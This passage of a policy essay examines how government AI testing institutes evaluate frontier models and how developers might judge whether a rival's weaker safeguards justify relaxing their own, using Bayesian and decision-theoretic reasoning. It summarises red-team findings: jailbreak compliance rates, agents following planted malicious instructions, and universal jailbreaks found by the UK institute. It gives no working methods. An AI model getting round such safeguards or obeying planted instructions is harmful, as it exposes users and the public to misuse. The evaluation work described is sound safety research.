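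The White House has also interfered with what CAISI publishes. In June 2026 officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In a letter, Republican senator Ted Budd asked the administration to let the work continue and to let CAISI publish it as far as possible (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). New reports appeared in July, but Khanna complained that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda in Chinese models, which its earlier evaluations had covered.

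#### The secret half of American testing

Some of the most important American testing now takes place outside CAISI. In the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2, 2026), President Trump told several agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and the defence of government networks, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

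An NSA official wants access to "all" AI models but would not say which companies take part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). On September 10, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the White House had still not published the detailed rules in the framework it completed in August.

People briefed on it said it covers only closed models and does not clearly define state-of-the-art capability, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It therefore excludes open-weight models, although agencies can still test them once they are public.

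These tests would do little to help a developer make a trigger finding. The government may share an assessment with developers when it thinks this appropriate, but a company could hardly cite a classified result in a public explanation of why it relaxed its safeguards. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides who meets it, with no outside body to catch its errors. The paper recommends bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, because they don't depend on money from AI developers and already have secure facilities.

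### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI has published the closest thing to official comparisons between competitors. The first large one, from September 2025, tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model outperformed the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks. The differences in safeguards were much larger. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8%. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models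 to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with.

Under a clause like OpenAI's, CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek would have been strong evidence of weaker safeguards but poor evidence of comparable capability. DeepSeek's models were less capable, and CAISI did not assess whether any of the models it tested had crossed a threshold in a developer's safety framework.

The next DeepSeek report shows why outside capability tests are useful. CAISI (2026) estimated in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. On the tests DeepSeek chose to publish, V4 looked roughly equal to models only two months old. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields, including a private software test and another test whose questions were not public, and found that V4 did about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

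CAISI combined the results with a simpler version of the statistical method behind Epoch AI's index. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On CAISI's scale, every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance on a task where V4 had an even chance. A developer that relied on DeepSeek's own figures could easily have judged the two systems comparable when they weren't. The report covered capability and cost but not safeguards, so it addressed only half of the comparison in a competitor clause.

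#### GLM-5.2

In July 2026 CAISI published a fuller assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The assessment compared capabilities, resistance to hijacking and safeguards against misuse. The table gives some of the capability scores from *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
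| Turning known software flaws into attacks (ExploitBench) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| Difficult hacking challenges | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (private test) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |

The four models score almost the same on the science questions, a well-known public test, but very differently on the private one. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and about equal overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. In cybersecurity, it was similar to Claude Opus 4.6 from February.

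The results on safeguards were mixed:

- GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks.
- It never refused to work on any of ten tasks that involved building an attack, where nobody had stated a malicious purpose.
- It answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than the American ones.
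- Publicly known hijacking attacks never succeeded against it.

The biology test measured whether the model answered and how detailed its answers were, but not whether they were right. A model that confidently gave wrong instructions would therefore look less safe than it was.

The test results from CAISI, the American institute, may be the most useful ones for a developer applying a competitor clause. CAISI ran Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on the same tests with their outer filters switched off, which neither company could normally do to the other's models. Each company could then see how the models compared without either having to publish anything. OpenAI, for example, could learn from CAISI's table that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which most outsiders couldn't use, was well ahead of GPT-5.5 at building attacks but not at hacking challenges.

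### Whether CAISI's comparisons are fair

The political leaders who oversee CAISI have made its results easier to dismiss. When it published its first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. CAISI was carrying out a presidential plan, which included instructions to evaluate Chinese models in particular. An institute can run honest tests and still mislead people if it looks for weaknesses mainly in foreign companies' models.

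In its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI also tested the safeguards of American and Chinese models under different conditions. It tested the American models through commercial services with their developers' filters on, but ran the Chinese models on its own servers with no filters outside the model. It did not test the services that Z.ai and DeepSeek offer their customers, and it acknowledges that those services might have given different results.

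Whether CAISI's set-up was unfair depends on what "comparable safeguards" means. The set-up is right for measuring the remaining risk, but a developer couldn't cite the result to show that Z.ai used no filters on its own service.

Some suspicions about CAISI's capability scores have good answers. CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks before it saw DeepSeek V4's results, so it couldn't pick the tests that made the model look worst. It reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. It also gave GLM-5.2 a special prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and the scores were 5–10% lower without it.

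DeepSeek estimates in its technical paper that V4 is about three to six months behind the leading models, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. CAISI estimates eight months, so they disagree about the size of the gap but agree that DeepSeek is behind. CAISI has also published results that help Chinese companies. It found that V4 was cheaper to run than a similar American model on five of seven benchmarks, and that GLM-5.2 was harder to hijack than other open models.

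CAISI's choice of which models to evaluate is harder to defend. It has agreements with five American developers, yet its detailed public evaluations since 2025 have been about Chinese models, measured against American ones. It has not published a similar report on xAI's safeguards, for example. The Chinese models are mostly open-weight. A developer needs an institute's help far more when a rival's model is closed, but CAISI has published much less about closed models.

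### What the UK institute publishes

The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department and is not a regulator. In 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff, which makes it one of the strongest public testers in the world. Companies give it access voluntarily, sometimes before release. OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they fixed weaknesses in their safeguards that the institute reported to them.

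The UK AI Security Institute has usually not said whose safeguards are weak. In May 2024 it published tests of five models under colour names such as Red and Purple, and found all of them highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks. In December 2025 it reported that its experts had found a universal jailbreak, a method that works on many kinds of dangerous request, for every system they had tested. This took them about ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later, but the institute did not name either model.

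The difference between ten minutes and seven hours would help a developer compare safeguards, but only if the results included names. Anonymity probably helps the institute keep its access, since few companies would volunteer for a public ranking they might lose. It also avoids showing criminals which product has the weakest safeguards. The results still show that safeguards can differ greatly between models released only months apart, so a developer shouldn't assume that a rival's safeguards are about as good as its own or that they haven't improved since last year.

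UK AISI is more open about capabilities. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* names Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as having made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability the institute has observed. The report also compares named open-weight models with named closed ones, to help defenders prepare for when such abilities become available without the same safeguards.

Britain has less of a national champion to protect than the US, although Google DeepMind is headquartered in London. But the British government has signed partnerships with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on using AI in public services and the economy. A rival without such a partnership might wonder whether the institute would publish a damaging result about one of these three companies.

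### How well testers agree

If two institutes tested the same model and got different results, a developer could cite the one it preferred. Joint tests could show how often results differ. The US and UK institutes have worked together since 2024, when they tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. That year they also joined Singapore's institute in a trial test of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta.

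In July 2026, the US and UK institutes tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published their main results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a week after the model's release and before Moonshot had made the weights available.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
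| Flaws for which it gained full control of the program | Not given here | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. With so few attempts, one success is consistent with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%, so the average number of steps is better evidence that Kimi K3 was behind. The simulated network also had no active defenders.

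The institutes found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. This is a weakness, but the tests do not show that its safeguards were worse than those of American models, because the institutes had switched off the American models' outer filters to measure their full ability.

A joint report also gives only one set of agreed results, so it can't show how much the institutes would have differed working separately. Separate tests of GLM-5.2 are more revealing. CAISI considered its cyber ability similar to Claude Opus 4.6's. The UK institute found it similar to Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks and to the slightly older Opus 4.5 elsewhere. In *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the private security company Irregular placed it in the same range as GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but found it less reliable.

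Three testers therefore agreed to within a few months of progress, which is encouraging for judging whether two models are roughly comparable. The tests were not fully independent, since CAISI used software developed by the UK institute, and a fault in it could affect both sets of results. Scores on the same test can also vary. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own assessment and 24% in the joint one weeks later, so a gap of two or three points is too small for a developer to base a finding on.

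There is no similar evidence that institutes agree about safeguards. A capability test has correct answers, but in a safeguard test the testers have to decide which requests are dangerous, how hard to attack the system, and how much detail counts as help. Two institutes would probably have to agree on those choices before either could confirm the other's result.

### What the EU can demand

The European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2, 2026, and its AI Office does most of the work. In 2025 the office had more than 125 staff, but they covered AI policy in general and not only the most advanced models. Under the EU's AI Act, it can proceed in stages:

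1. It can require a company to supply documents and other information about a model (Article 91).
2. If these are not enough to judge whether the company complies with the law, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so (Article 92). It can demand access through the company's interface or by other technical means, including source code.
3. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the company to reduce it, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93).

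The AI Office can also evaluate a model to investigate "systemic risk", which covers large-scale harm from the most capable models. A company that refuses access or gives false information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Of the three bodies, only the AI Office could therefore insist on testing an unwilling competitor's model.

The EU AI Office should have unusually good material for comparing models. Companies that signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice promised to send the office a report on each of their most advanced models, including its risks and safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all signed that chapter, so the office can read about competing models in roughly the same format. Meta refused to sign, and the largest Chinese developers have not signed, though the AI Act still applies to any model they place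 on the EU market.

The office may not be able to test a system that a company uses only internally, because the Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. Its evaluations also differ from a trigger finding because they check whether a company meets its own legal duties. A company can meet those duties with weaker safeguards than a rival's, or breach them with stronger ones.

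A competitor would rarely learn the results. Article 78 requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, so OpenAI couldn't ask to see xAI's report. It could learn something from a public decision to fine a company or restrict its model. But if the Commission forced the company to repair its safeguards, OpenAI would no longer have a reason to lower its own. A developer that suspects a rival's system is dangerous can pass its evidence to the AI Office, which may do more for public safety than a finding that the trigger has been met.

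### Confirming a finding in confidence

An institute could act as a go-between. A developer would submit its evidence that a rival had a comparable system with weaker safeguards. The institute would check this against what it knew from its own access and answer yes, no or "cannot tell", without giving reasons.

A government testing institute would give the developer a second opinion from a body that gains nothing if the developer cuts its safeguards. Rivals would not have to exchange sensitive information directly, which would reduce the risk under competition law. CAISI could assess the capabilities of American models fairly soon, since it has tested several companies' systems without their outer filters. The research centres that the Federation of American Scientists recommends might do this work with more independence from the White House.

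If the institute confirmed a finding about a rival's unreleased system, even with a one-word answer, the developer that asked would learn that the system existed, was dangerous and had weak safeguards. The rival had provided its model for national security testing, not to help a competitor save money, and might end its voluntary agreement. Companies with the weakest safeguards would have the most reason to leave, so the institute could end up with access only to companies that nobody was worried about.

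Requiring the rival's consent would protect the institute's access, but a company with poor safeguards would probably refuse. Warning the rival first and giving it time to fix the problem would be better. The institute could then confirm the problem only if the rival did nothing.

Outsiders would also have to take the institute's answer on trust. Section 4.3 requires OpenAI to support its comparison with information, and a statement that the institute agrees would give the public little to check. None of the three bodies is known to offer this kind of confirmation.

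### Publishing a comparison

Publishing a testing institute's findings would solve the problem of trust, because everyone could examine the tests and the rival could point out mistakes. Other developers could use the same results. Publication would also press the company with weaker safeguards to improve, whereas a private answer mainly helps the developer that wants to relax its rules.

CAISI and the UK institute have assessed models' capabilities quickly. The Kimi K3 assessment took a week, and the one on GLM-5.2 appeared about a month after the model's release. METR's review of Anthropic, by comparison, took eleven weeks. But the institutes tested only what the models could do and whether they refused requests. Assessing account monitoring and protection against theft would take longer, because testers would need inside access to both companies.

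Attackers could use a public ranking of safeguards to find the weakest product. Institutes could limit this risk by reporting broad grades and leaving out the attack methods that worked, or by waiting to publish until the company had repaired the flaw. But if they waited, the published result would describe protections that no longer existed.

An institute could publish only its comparison of safeguards, to avoid speeding up a race over capabilities. A good grade for a rival's safeguards would be enough to rule out a finding that the trigger had been met.

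The institutes' freedom to publish is still the weak point. A company can withdraw from a voluntary scheme, and the White House has paused CAISI's reports once. A joint report by institutes from several countries would be harder for one government to suppress or slant. The UK and US have produced such a report on a Chinese model, but publishing one on an American company's safeguards would be a much better test of neutrality.

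### Deciding whether a developer may relax its safeguards

A public body could also make the final decision. The argument is that the public would suffer most from a mistake, so its representatives should decide. A government can weigh the total risk better than a company, and may know about threats that it can't share. Anthropic's first policy reflected part of this reasoning, since its emergency exception required the company to consult government authorities.

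None of the three institutes has this role today. President Trump's order explicitly does not create any mandatory licence or approval for new models. The UK institute is not a regulator. The AI Office can order a company to reduce risk, but it has no duty under the AI Act to approve weaker safeguards because a rival's are worse.

The strongest objection is that permission would look like approval. A company could tell its critics, and perhaps a court, that the government had agreed to the change. Officials would have a reason to defend the decision even if new evidence went against it. They might also accept a domestic company's weaker safeguards as necessary to stay ahead of China, and an institute with a mandate to secure American dominance would find it hard to refuse permission.

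Delay is a less serious objection than it seems, because existing safeguards stay in place while an institute considers a request to relax them. The wait mainly disadvantages the developer and does little harm to the public. Delay would matter more if the developer urgently needed to release a defensive tool.

If a government confirms that a rival's safeguards are dangerously weak, having the rival's system shut down may be better than letting other developers weaken their safeguards to match. In June 2026 Anthropic disabled its new model Fable 5 after a White House directive. PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* reports that officials feared users could get past safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons. A Wall Street Journal reporter told PBS that this was the first known case of the government in effect telling the company to shut down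 its models as unsafe.

The government's direct approach removed the dangerous product and gave no developer a reason to relax its safeguards. But it was a poor example of neutral judgement. Few details were public, the administration had already clashed with Anthropic, and the following month FAR.AI listed Fable 5 among the models that withstood its attacks, though Anthropic may have strengthened the model in between. A competitor that took the directive as proof of weak safeguards and lowered its own would have been right for a short time at most.

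Governments can't deal with every rival this way. They can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, and the US government can't order a Chinese company to improve its filters. A competitor clause could still matter in those cases, and an institute could help most by measuring the total risk, including how many attackers would switch to the unprotected model. NIST has begun work on part of this problem. It says that in late 2026 it asked for comments, due by February 22, 2027, on draft practices for measuring "uplift", meaning how much AI improves what people can do.

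### What developers have proposed

Proposals that AI companies made in 2026 would give neutral testers more evidence. Kaplan wants independent auditors inside the companies to check a shared set of measurements. Pachocki's plan for common limits on pretraining loss would also need someone to verify each company's figures and its progress on safety. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that the White House presented a voluntary safety pact in September, after Trump met the leaders of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Companies that signed it pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

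These proposals are designed to make AI development safer, not to settle whether a competitor clause applies, but they could make that easier to judge if companies accepted the same tester and the same tests. Rivals would also notice if a company left a common scheme, whereas it can leave a private arrangement with an institute unnoticed. The proposals would be more useful if companies also agreed, before knowing who would come last, that the tester could publish a comparison of their safeguards.

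## Rumour, error and how much proof to require

Rival companies don't yet share a tester, so a developer will probably first hear of a rival's dangerous and poorly protected system through a leak, a news story or a remark at a conference. The developer then has to decide how much to believe the report, and how sure it must be before it lowers one of its own safeguards.

### How far one report should move belief

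Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the situation described in its competitor clause exists. A news story then claims that a rival has released a dangerous model with hardly any filters. The developer would expect such a story in 60% of cases where the situation exists and 20% of cases where it doesn't, so the story is three times as likely if the situation exists.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, is simplest when it uses odds:

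new odds = old odds × (chance of the story if the trigger is real ÷ chance of the story if it is not)

A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by three gives odds of 3 to 9, or a probability of 25%. The story has more than doubled the developer's probability estimate, but the trigger is still three times as likely to be false as real.

Each further report of the same strength multiplies the odds by three again, provided it is independent of the others.

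| Independent reports | Odds | Probability that the trigger is real |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| 2 | 9 to 9 | 50% |
| 3 | 27 to 9 | 75% |
| 4 | 81 to 9 | 90% |

Journalists and analysts often repeat each other. If there is an even chance that a second story copies the first, it raises the probability only from 25% to 31%, because copies appear whether or not the original was right. If every later story is a copy, the probability stays at 25% no matter how many there are.

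A ratio of three is also too high for gossip, because rumours about reckless rivals are common in a competitive industry. If a rumour would circulate 50% of the time when the claim is true and 40% of the time when it is false, hearing it should raise a 10% belief in the claim to about 12%.

A developer should choose the starting figure as carefully as the ratio. It could reasonably start much higher for an open-weight model, since the model's protections against misuse are almost certainly weak and only its capability is in doubt. The developer should start lower for a company that publishes detailed tests of its safeguards. The best basis for the figure would be a record of how often similar suspicions have proved right, but no company is known to keep one.

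### How sure a developer needs to be

Let *p* be the probability that the trigger is real. Let *B* be the benefit of a justified adjustment and *C* the cost of a false trigger, both compared with leaving the safeguards alone. If the developer adjusts, it gains *B* with probability *p* and loses *C* with probability 1 − *p*. The expected result is

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*

This is positive only if

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

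If the cost of a mistake (*C*) equals the benefit of being right (*B*), the developer should act once it is more than 50% sure. That threshold rises to 90% if *C* is nine times *B*, and to 99% if *C* is 99 times *B*. Even four independent reports of the kind in the table would only just reach the 90% threshold.

*B* includes the computing power and time the developer saves, and whatever the public gains from getting a useful product sooner. *C* includes the extra harm from attacks and misbehaving models, most of which falls on people outside the company. If the developer bears only a ninth of *C* and ignores the rest, it will set the threshold at 50% when it should be 90%.

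*C* is probably much larger than *B*. In the earlier example where attackers could switch freely between two models, relaxing safeguards by mistake added about 33 successful attacks, while the savings were the same as if the developer had been right. *C* also rises with the model's ability. Mistakenly relaxing the safeguards on a Critical model such as Astra could do far more damage than the same mistake with an ordinary chatbot, so the decision calls for more proof.

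Nobody can measure *B* and *C* precisely, but rough guesses are enough to apply the rule. If *C* is between 5 and 20 times *B*, the bar is between 83% and 95%. Even without a narrower range, a developer knows that being 25% or 50% confident isn't nearly enough.

The probability in the rule is the chance that the whole finding is right. A trigger finding rests on five claims about the rival's system, its capability, its safeguards, the baseline risk and the effect of an adjustment. If the claims are independent, a developer has to be about 98% sure of each to be 90% sure of all five. OpenAI sets no percentage for "rigorously confirm", but those words would be hard to defend for a conclusion with a one in three chance of being wrong.

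### How errors grow across an industry

A bar that looks strict for one company can be too low for several companies that are all watching each other.

#### Five developers with the same rule

Suppose five developers each have a competitor clause, and each has a 5% chance of a false trigger in a given year. If their errors are independent, the chance of at least one false trigger that year is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. With ten developers, it would be about 40%. To keep the chance of any false trigger among the five at 5%, each developer would have to reduce its own chance to about 1%.

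This is an example of the unilateralist's curse, which the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe in a 2016 paper of that name. They consider groups in which any member can act in a way that affects everyone. In one of their cases, scientists have accidentally created a dangerous virus and disagree about whether to publish. Most think publishing is too risky, but one mentions the discovery at a conference and the details soon spread.

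If each member of a group estimates the value of acting, with some random error, and acts when the estimate is positive, the most optimistic member determines whether anyone acts. A larger group is more likely to include someone who badly overrates a harmful step, even if every member is careful and well-meaning.

Competitor clauses fit this pattern when attackers can choose the weakest service, because one company's mistake then undoes part of the others' work. They fit it less well when the safeguards protect only the company's own staff and systems. The developers' errors may also not be independent. If all five rely on the same leaked document, the chance of any false trigger falls back to 5%, but all five would make the mistake together.

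Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that members of such a group hold back more than their own judgement suggests, for example by deferring to the group's view. A developer can do this by asking why its competitors haven't acted. Suppose four other companies have looked at similar but independent evidence, and each would have invoked its clause 20% of the time if the trigger were real and 5% of the time if it weren't. If none of them has, a developer that was 90% confident the trigger was real should lower its confidence to about 82%, which is below the threshold. Silence from companies that have no such clause, or that never looked, shouldn't change its confidence.

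#### The worst-looking of several rivals

A developer with several competitors will naturally investigate the one that looks worst. Suppose five competitors are equally safe and a test measures each with a normally distributed random error. The lowest of the five results will on average be 1.16 standard deviations below the true level.

If all five rivals would score 80 out of 100 on a perfect test, and the actual test's error has a standard deviation of 10 points, the lowest measured score will be about 68. A developer whose own true score is also 80 would see a gap of 12 points that doesn't exist. If it ran five different tests on each rival and picked the lowest of the 25 scores, that score would be about 60.

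A developer can correct this bias by testing the worst-looking rival again with new questions and ignoring the result that drew attention to it. The new error is independent of the old one, so the second score will average 80. News coverage has the same bias, since journalists are more likely to write about the company that did worst, but this is harder to correct.

#### When one company relaxes and others follow

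A false trigger can also make the developer's mistaken belief come true. Suppose two companies each block 90% of attackers, but each underestimates the other's rate by 5 percentage points. Each treats any shortfall as a lack of comparable safeguards and lowers its own rate to 2 points above its estimate of the other's.

| Move | Who moves | Block rate it sees at the other company | Its own new block rate |
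|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Company A | 85% | 87% |
| 2 | Company B | 82% | 84% |
| 3 | Company A | 79% | 81% |
| 4 | Company B | 76% | 78% |
| 5 | Company A | 73% | 75% |

After five moves, the share of attackers who get past Company A has risen from 10% to 25%. Both companies believe throughout that they have kept the promise in OpenAI's clause to stay more protective than the other developer. Only the first finding that the other company's safeguards are weaker is wholly false. From the second move on, they really are weaker, though by less than the company making the move thinks.

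OpenAI requires that an adjustment not meaningfully increase the overall risk, which should stop this, but a company might judge each 3-point step too small to count. A minimum gap would work better. If the companies had agreed to ignore differences of less than 10 points, neither would have made an adjustment, because the error was only 5 points.

The relaxation can also mislead other companies about the original rival. Suppose a third company has heard the rumour and thinks there is a 25% chance that the trigger is real. It then learns that Company A has invoked its clause. If it assumes that A would do so in 60% of real cases and 5% of false ones, the announcement is 12 times as likely if the trigger is real, and its estimate rises to 80%. But if A acted on the same rumour, the announcement adds no new evidence and the estimate should stay at 25%. OpenAI's clause doesn't require the company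 to say what evidence it relied on, so others might be unable to tell whether it acted on the same rumour.

The blogger thezvi worries in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that two companies might each claim the other is the reckless one. To prevent this, thezvi would require that the developer's model be no more capable than the rival's and that its protections clearly include everything the rival does and more, in the view of a trusted third party. Neither company in the example could have met that test with a two-point margin it had estimated itself.

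### Decisions based on mistaken beliefs about a rival

The best-known case is the missile gap. After Sputnik was launched in October 1957, American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union could have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, tended to give the highest estimates. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president partly on the claim that the United States was falling behind.

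Satellite photographs eventually showed that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than the United States had feared. In September 1961, US intelligence agencies estimated that it had between 10 and 25 launchers able to hit the United States, and historians now often put the number at four. By then the United States had sped up its own missile programmes and arranged to place medium-range missiles in Europe, including Turkey. The missiles in Turkey became one of Khrushchev's reasons for sending Soviet missiles to Cuba in 1962, so the mistaken American belief helped to create a real threat.

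The United States continued its build-up even after it had better information, and went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In a 1967 speech, Defence Secretary Robert McNamara acknowledged that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

The Manhattan Project is an even clearer case of people keeping to a decision after the reason for it had gone. American and British scientists began work on an atomic bomb largely because they feared that Germany would build one first. In November 1944, an Allied intelligence mission captured papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The project continued, and although the physicist Joseph Rotblat left when he learned that the German threat had gone, almost all of his colleagues stayed.

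Both cases concern governments and weapons in or near wartime, and the mistake led them to build more weapons, whereas a false trigger would lead a company to reduce its safeguards. But the evidence problems are similar. The rival was secretive and sometimes boastful, the people making the estimates had a stake in the answer, and the mistake was corrected only after the governments had made their commitments.

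Early accounts of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek were wrong in both directions. In January 2025, many news stories said it had built its R1 model for less than $6 million, and on January 27 the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value. The cost figure came from DeepSeek's technical paper on V3, the earlier model on which R1 was based. It covered only V3's final training run and, as the paper stated, excluded earlier research and experiments. The research firm SemiAnalysis soon estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware over its history.

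That same month, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, said he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. SemiAnalysis thought the total was about right but included many weaker chips designed for the Chinese market. A competitor that believed Wang would have overestimated DeepSeek's hardware, and one that believed the earlier story would have greatly overestimated its efficiency. Neither story included information about DeepSeek's safeguards.

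News about safeguards can change just as fast. Constantin's article on the reported break-up of OpenAI's catastrophic-risk team was updated a day after it appeared to include the company's denial. Its headline now ends "what changed, and what is disputed", but the title in the page's code is still an unqualified claim that OpenAI split up the team. The dispute remains unsettled, but a rival that had waited a day would have known about it.

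### What happens when the evidence is unclear

Developers will often be unsure whether a rival has a comparable system without comparable safeguards, so it matters what a clause requires until they know. Under OpenAI's clause, the company keeps its safeguards as they are unless it can rigorously confirm that a rival has such a system, so they stay in place when evidence is missing or ambiguous.

Anthropic's current policy has the opposite default. It contains two commitments to delay development and deployment that depend on competitors, and both apply only if the evidence about those competitors is good. The commitments cover "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

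| | OpenAI, section 4.3 | Anthropic, if it is in the lead | Anthropic, if competitors are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company must establish | A rival has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | No competitor will soon have a highly capable model | All competitors with such a model, now or soon, can argue strongly that they have contained catastrophic risk |
| Standard of evidence | Rigorous confirmation | Clear evidence | Strong evidence |
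| What follows | It may lower its safeguards | It must delay until it can make such an argument itself | It must delay until it at least matches their overall risk reduction |
| If the evidence is unclear | Safeguards stay in place | No duty to delay | No duty to delay |

A third commitment applies when a competitor has made a significant improvement that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic then has to make a significant effort to catch up, but doesn't have to delay anything.

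The conditions for delay are hard to meet because Anthropic would have to establish something about every relevant competitor. If there were four and Anthropic were independently 90% sure that each was safe, it would be only 66% sure that all of them were. To be confident that it was in the lead, it would also have to rule out secret models at other companies. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, acknowledges that AI companies rarely share the data behind such comparisons.

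Anthropic's commitment for when it is in the lead also makes a delay easier to end than to start. Starting one takes clear evidence, but it can end once the company "no longer" believes it has a significant lead. Suppose Anthropic is 80% sure of its lead and hears a rumour that is five times as likely to arise if a rival has caught up as if none has. Its confidence falls to 44%, which might be enough to end the delay. A rumour could therefore remove a precaution more easily under Anthropic's policy than under OpenAI's.

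#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic argued that total risk depends on what all developers do. It said that if one developer paused to improve its safety measures while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the careful one would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. It said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

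In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development.

Anthropic also says it has restraints beyond its commitments about competitors. It plans to keep certain protections whatever others do, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the commitments don't cover. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the new policy from inside the company, defends it by saying that developers know too little to choose good binding commitments years ahead. He also denies that Anthropic can revise its policy at will, pointing out that this revision took about a year.

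#### What critics say

The objection most relevant to competitor clauses is that Anthropic's commitments don't cover the most likely case, in which a close competitor has weaker safeguards. The first commitment doesn't apply because Anthropic has no clear lead, the second doesn't apply because its competitors are not all safe, and a careless rival has no better measure for Anthropic to copy under the third. Critics expect that Anthropic would then go ahead, as long as it considered its own safeguards sufficiently better.

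The duties that the policy places on Anthropic when it relies on marginal risk would still apply in this case. They make the decision more visible, but they don't require a delay or set a minimum level of protection relative to the rival.

Critics also object that Anthropic decides for itself whether an argument for its safety is strong. Some fear that "the others are worse" will become an excuse for almost any risk, and that when a company known for caution says it can't slow down alone, it makes it harder for others to accept what they would lose by slowing down. Several of these critics still gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change openly instead of breaking a promise later.

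#### Which default is better

The rule for acting on uncertain evidence also applies to delays. A delay is worthwhile if the probability that it is justified exceeds *C*/(*B* + *C*), where *C* is the cost of an unnecessary delay and *B* is the benefit of a justified one. If *B* is nine times *C*, the threshold is 1/(9 + 1), or 10%, so requiring clear or strong evidence would be far too demanding.

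Anthropic would probably answer that an unnecessary delay does much more harm than this, because it could let a less careful company take the lead. The disagreement is mainly about what happens after a careful developer slows down. If its rivals are far behind, or if its delay leads others to slow down too, the delay does little harm and Anthropic's default is too permissive. The default is easier to defend if a careless rival would quickly take the developer's place.

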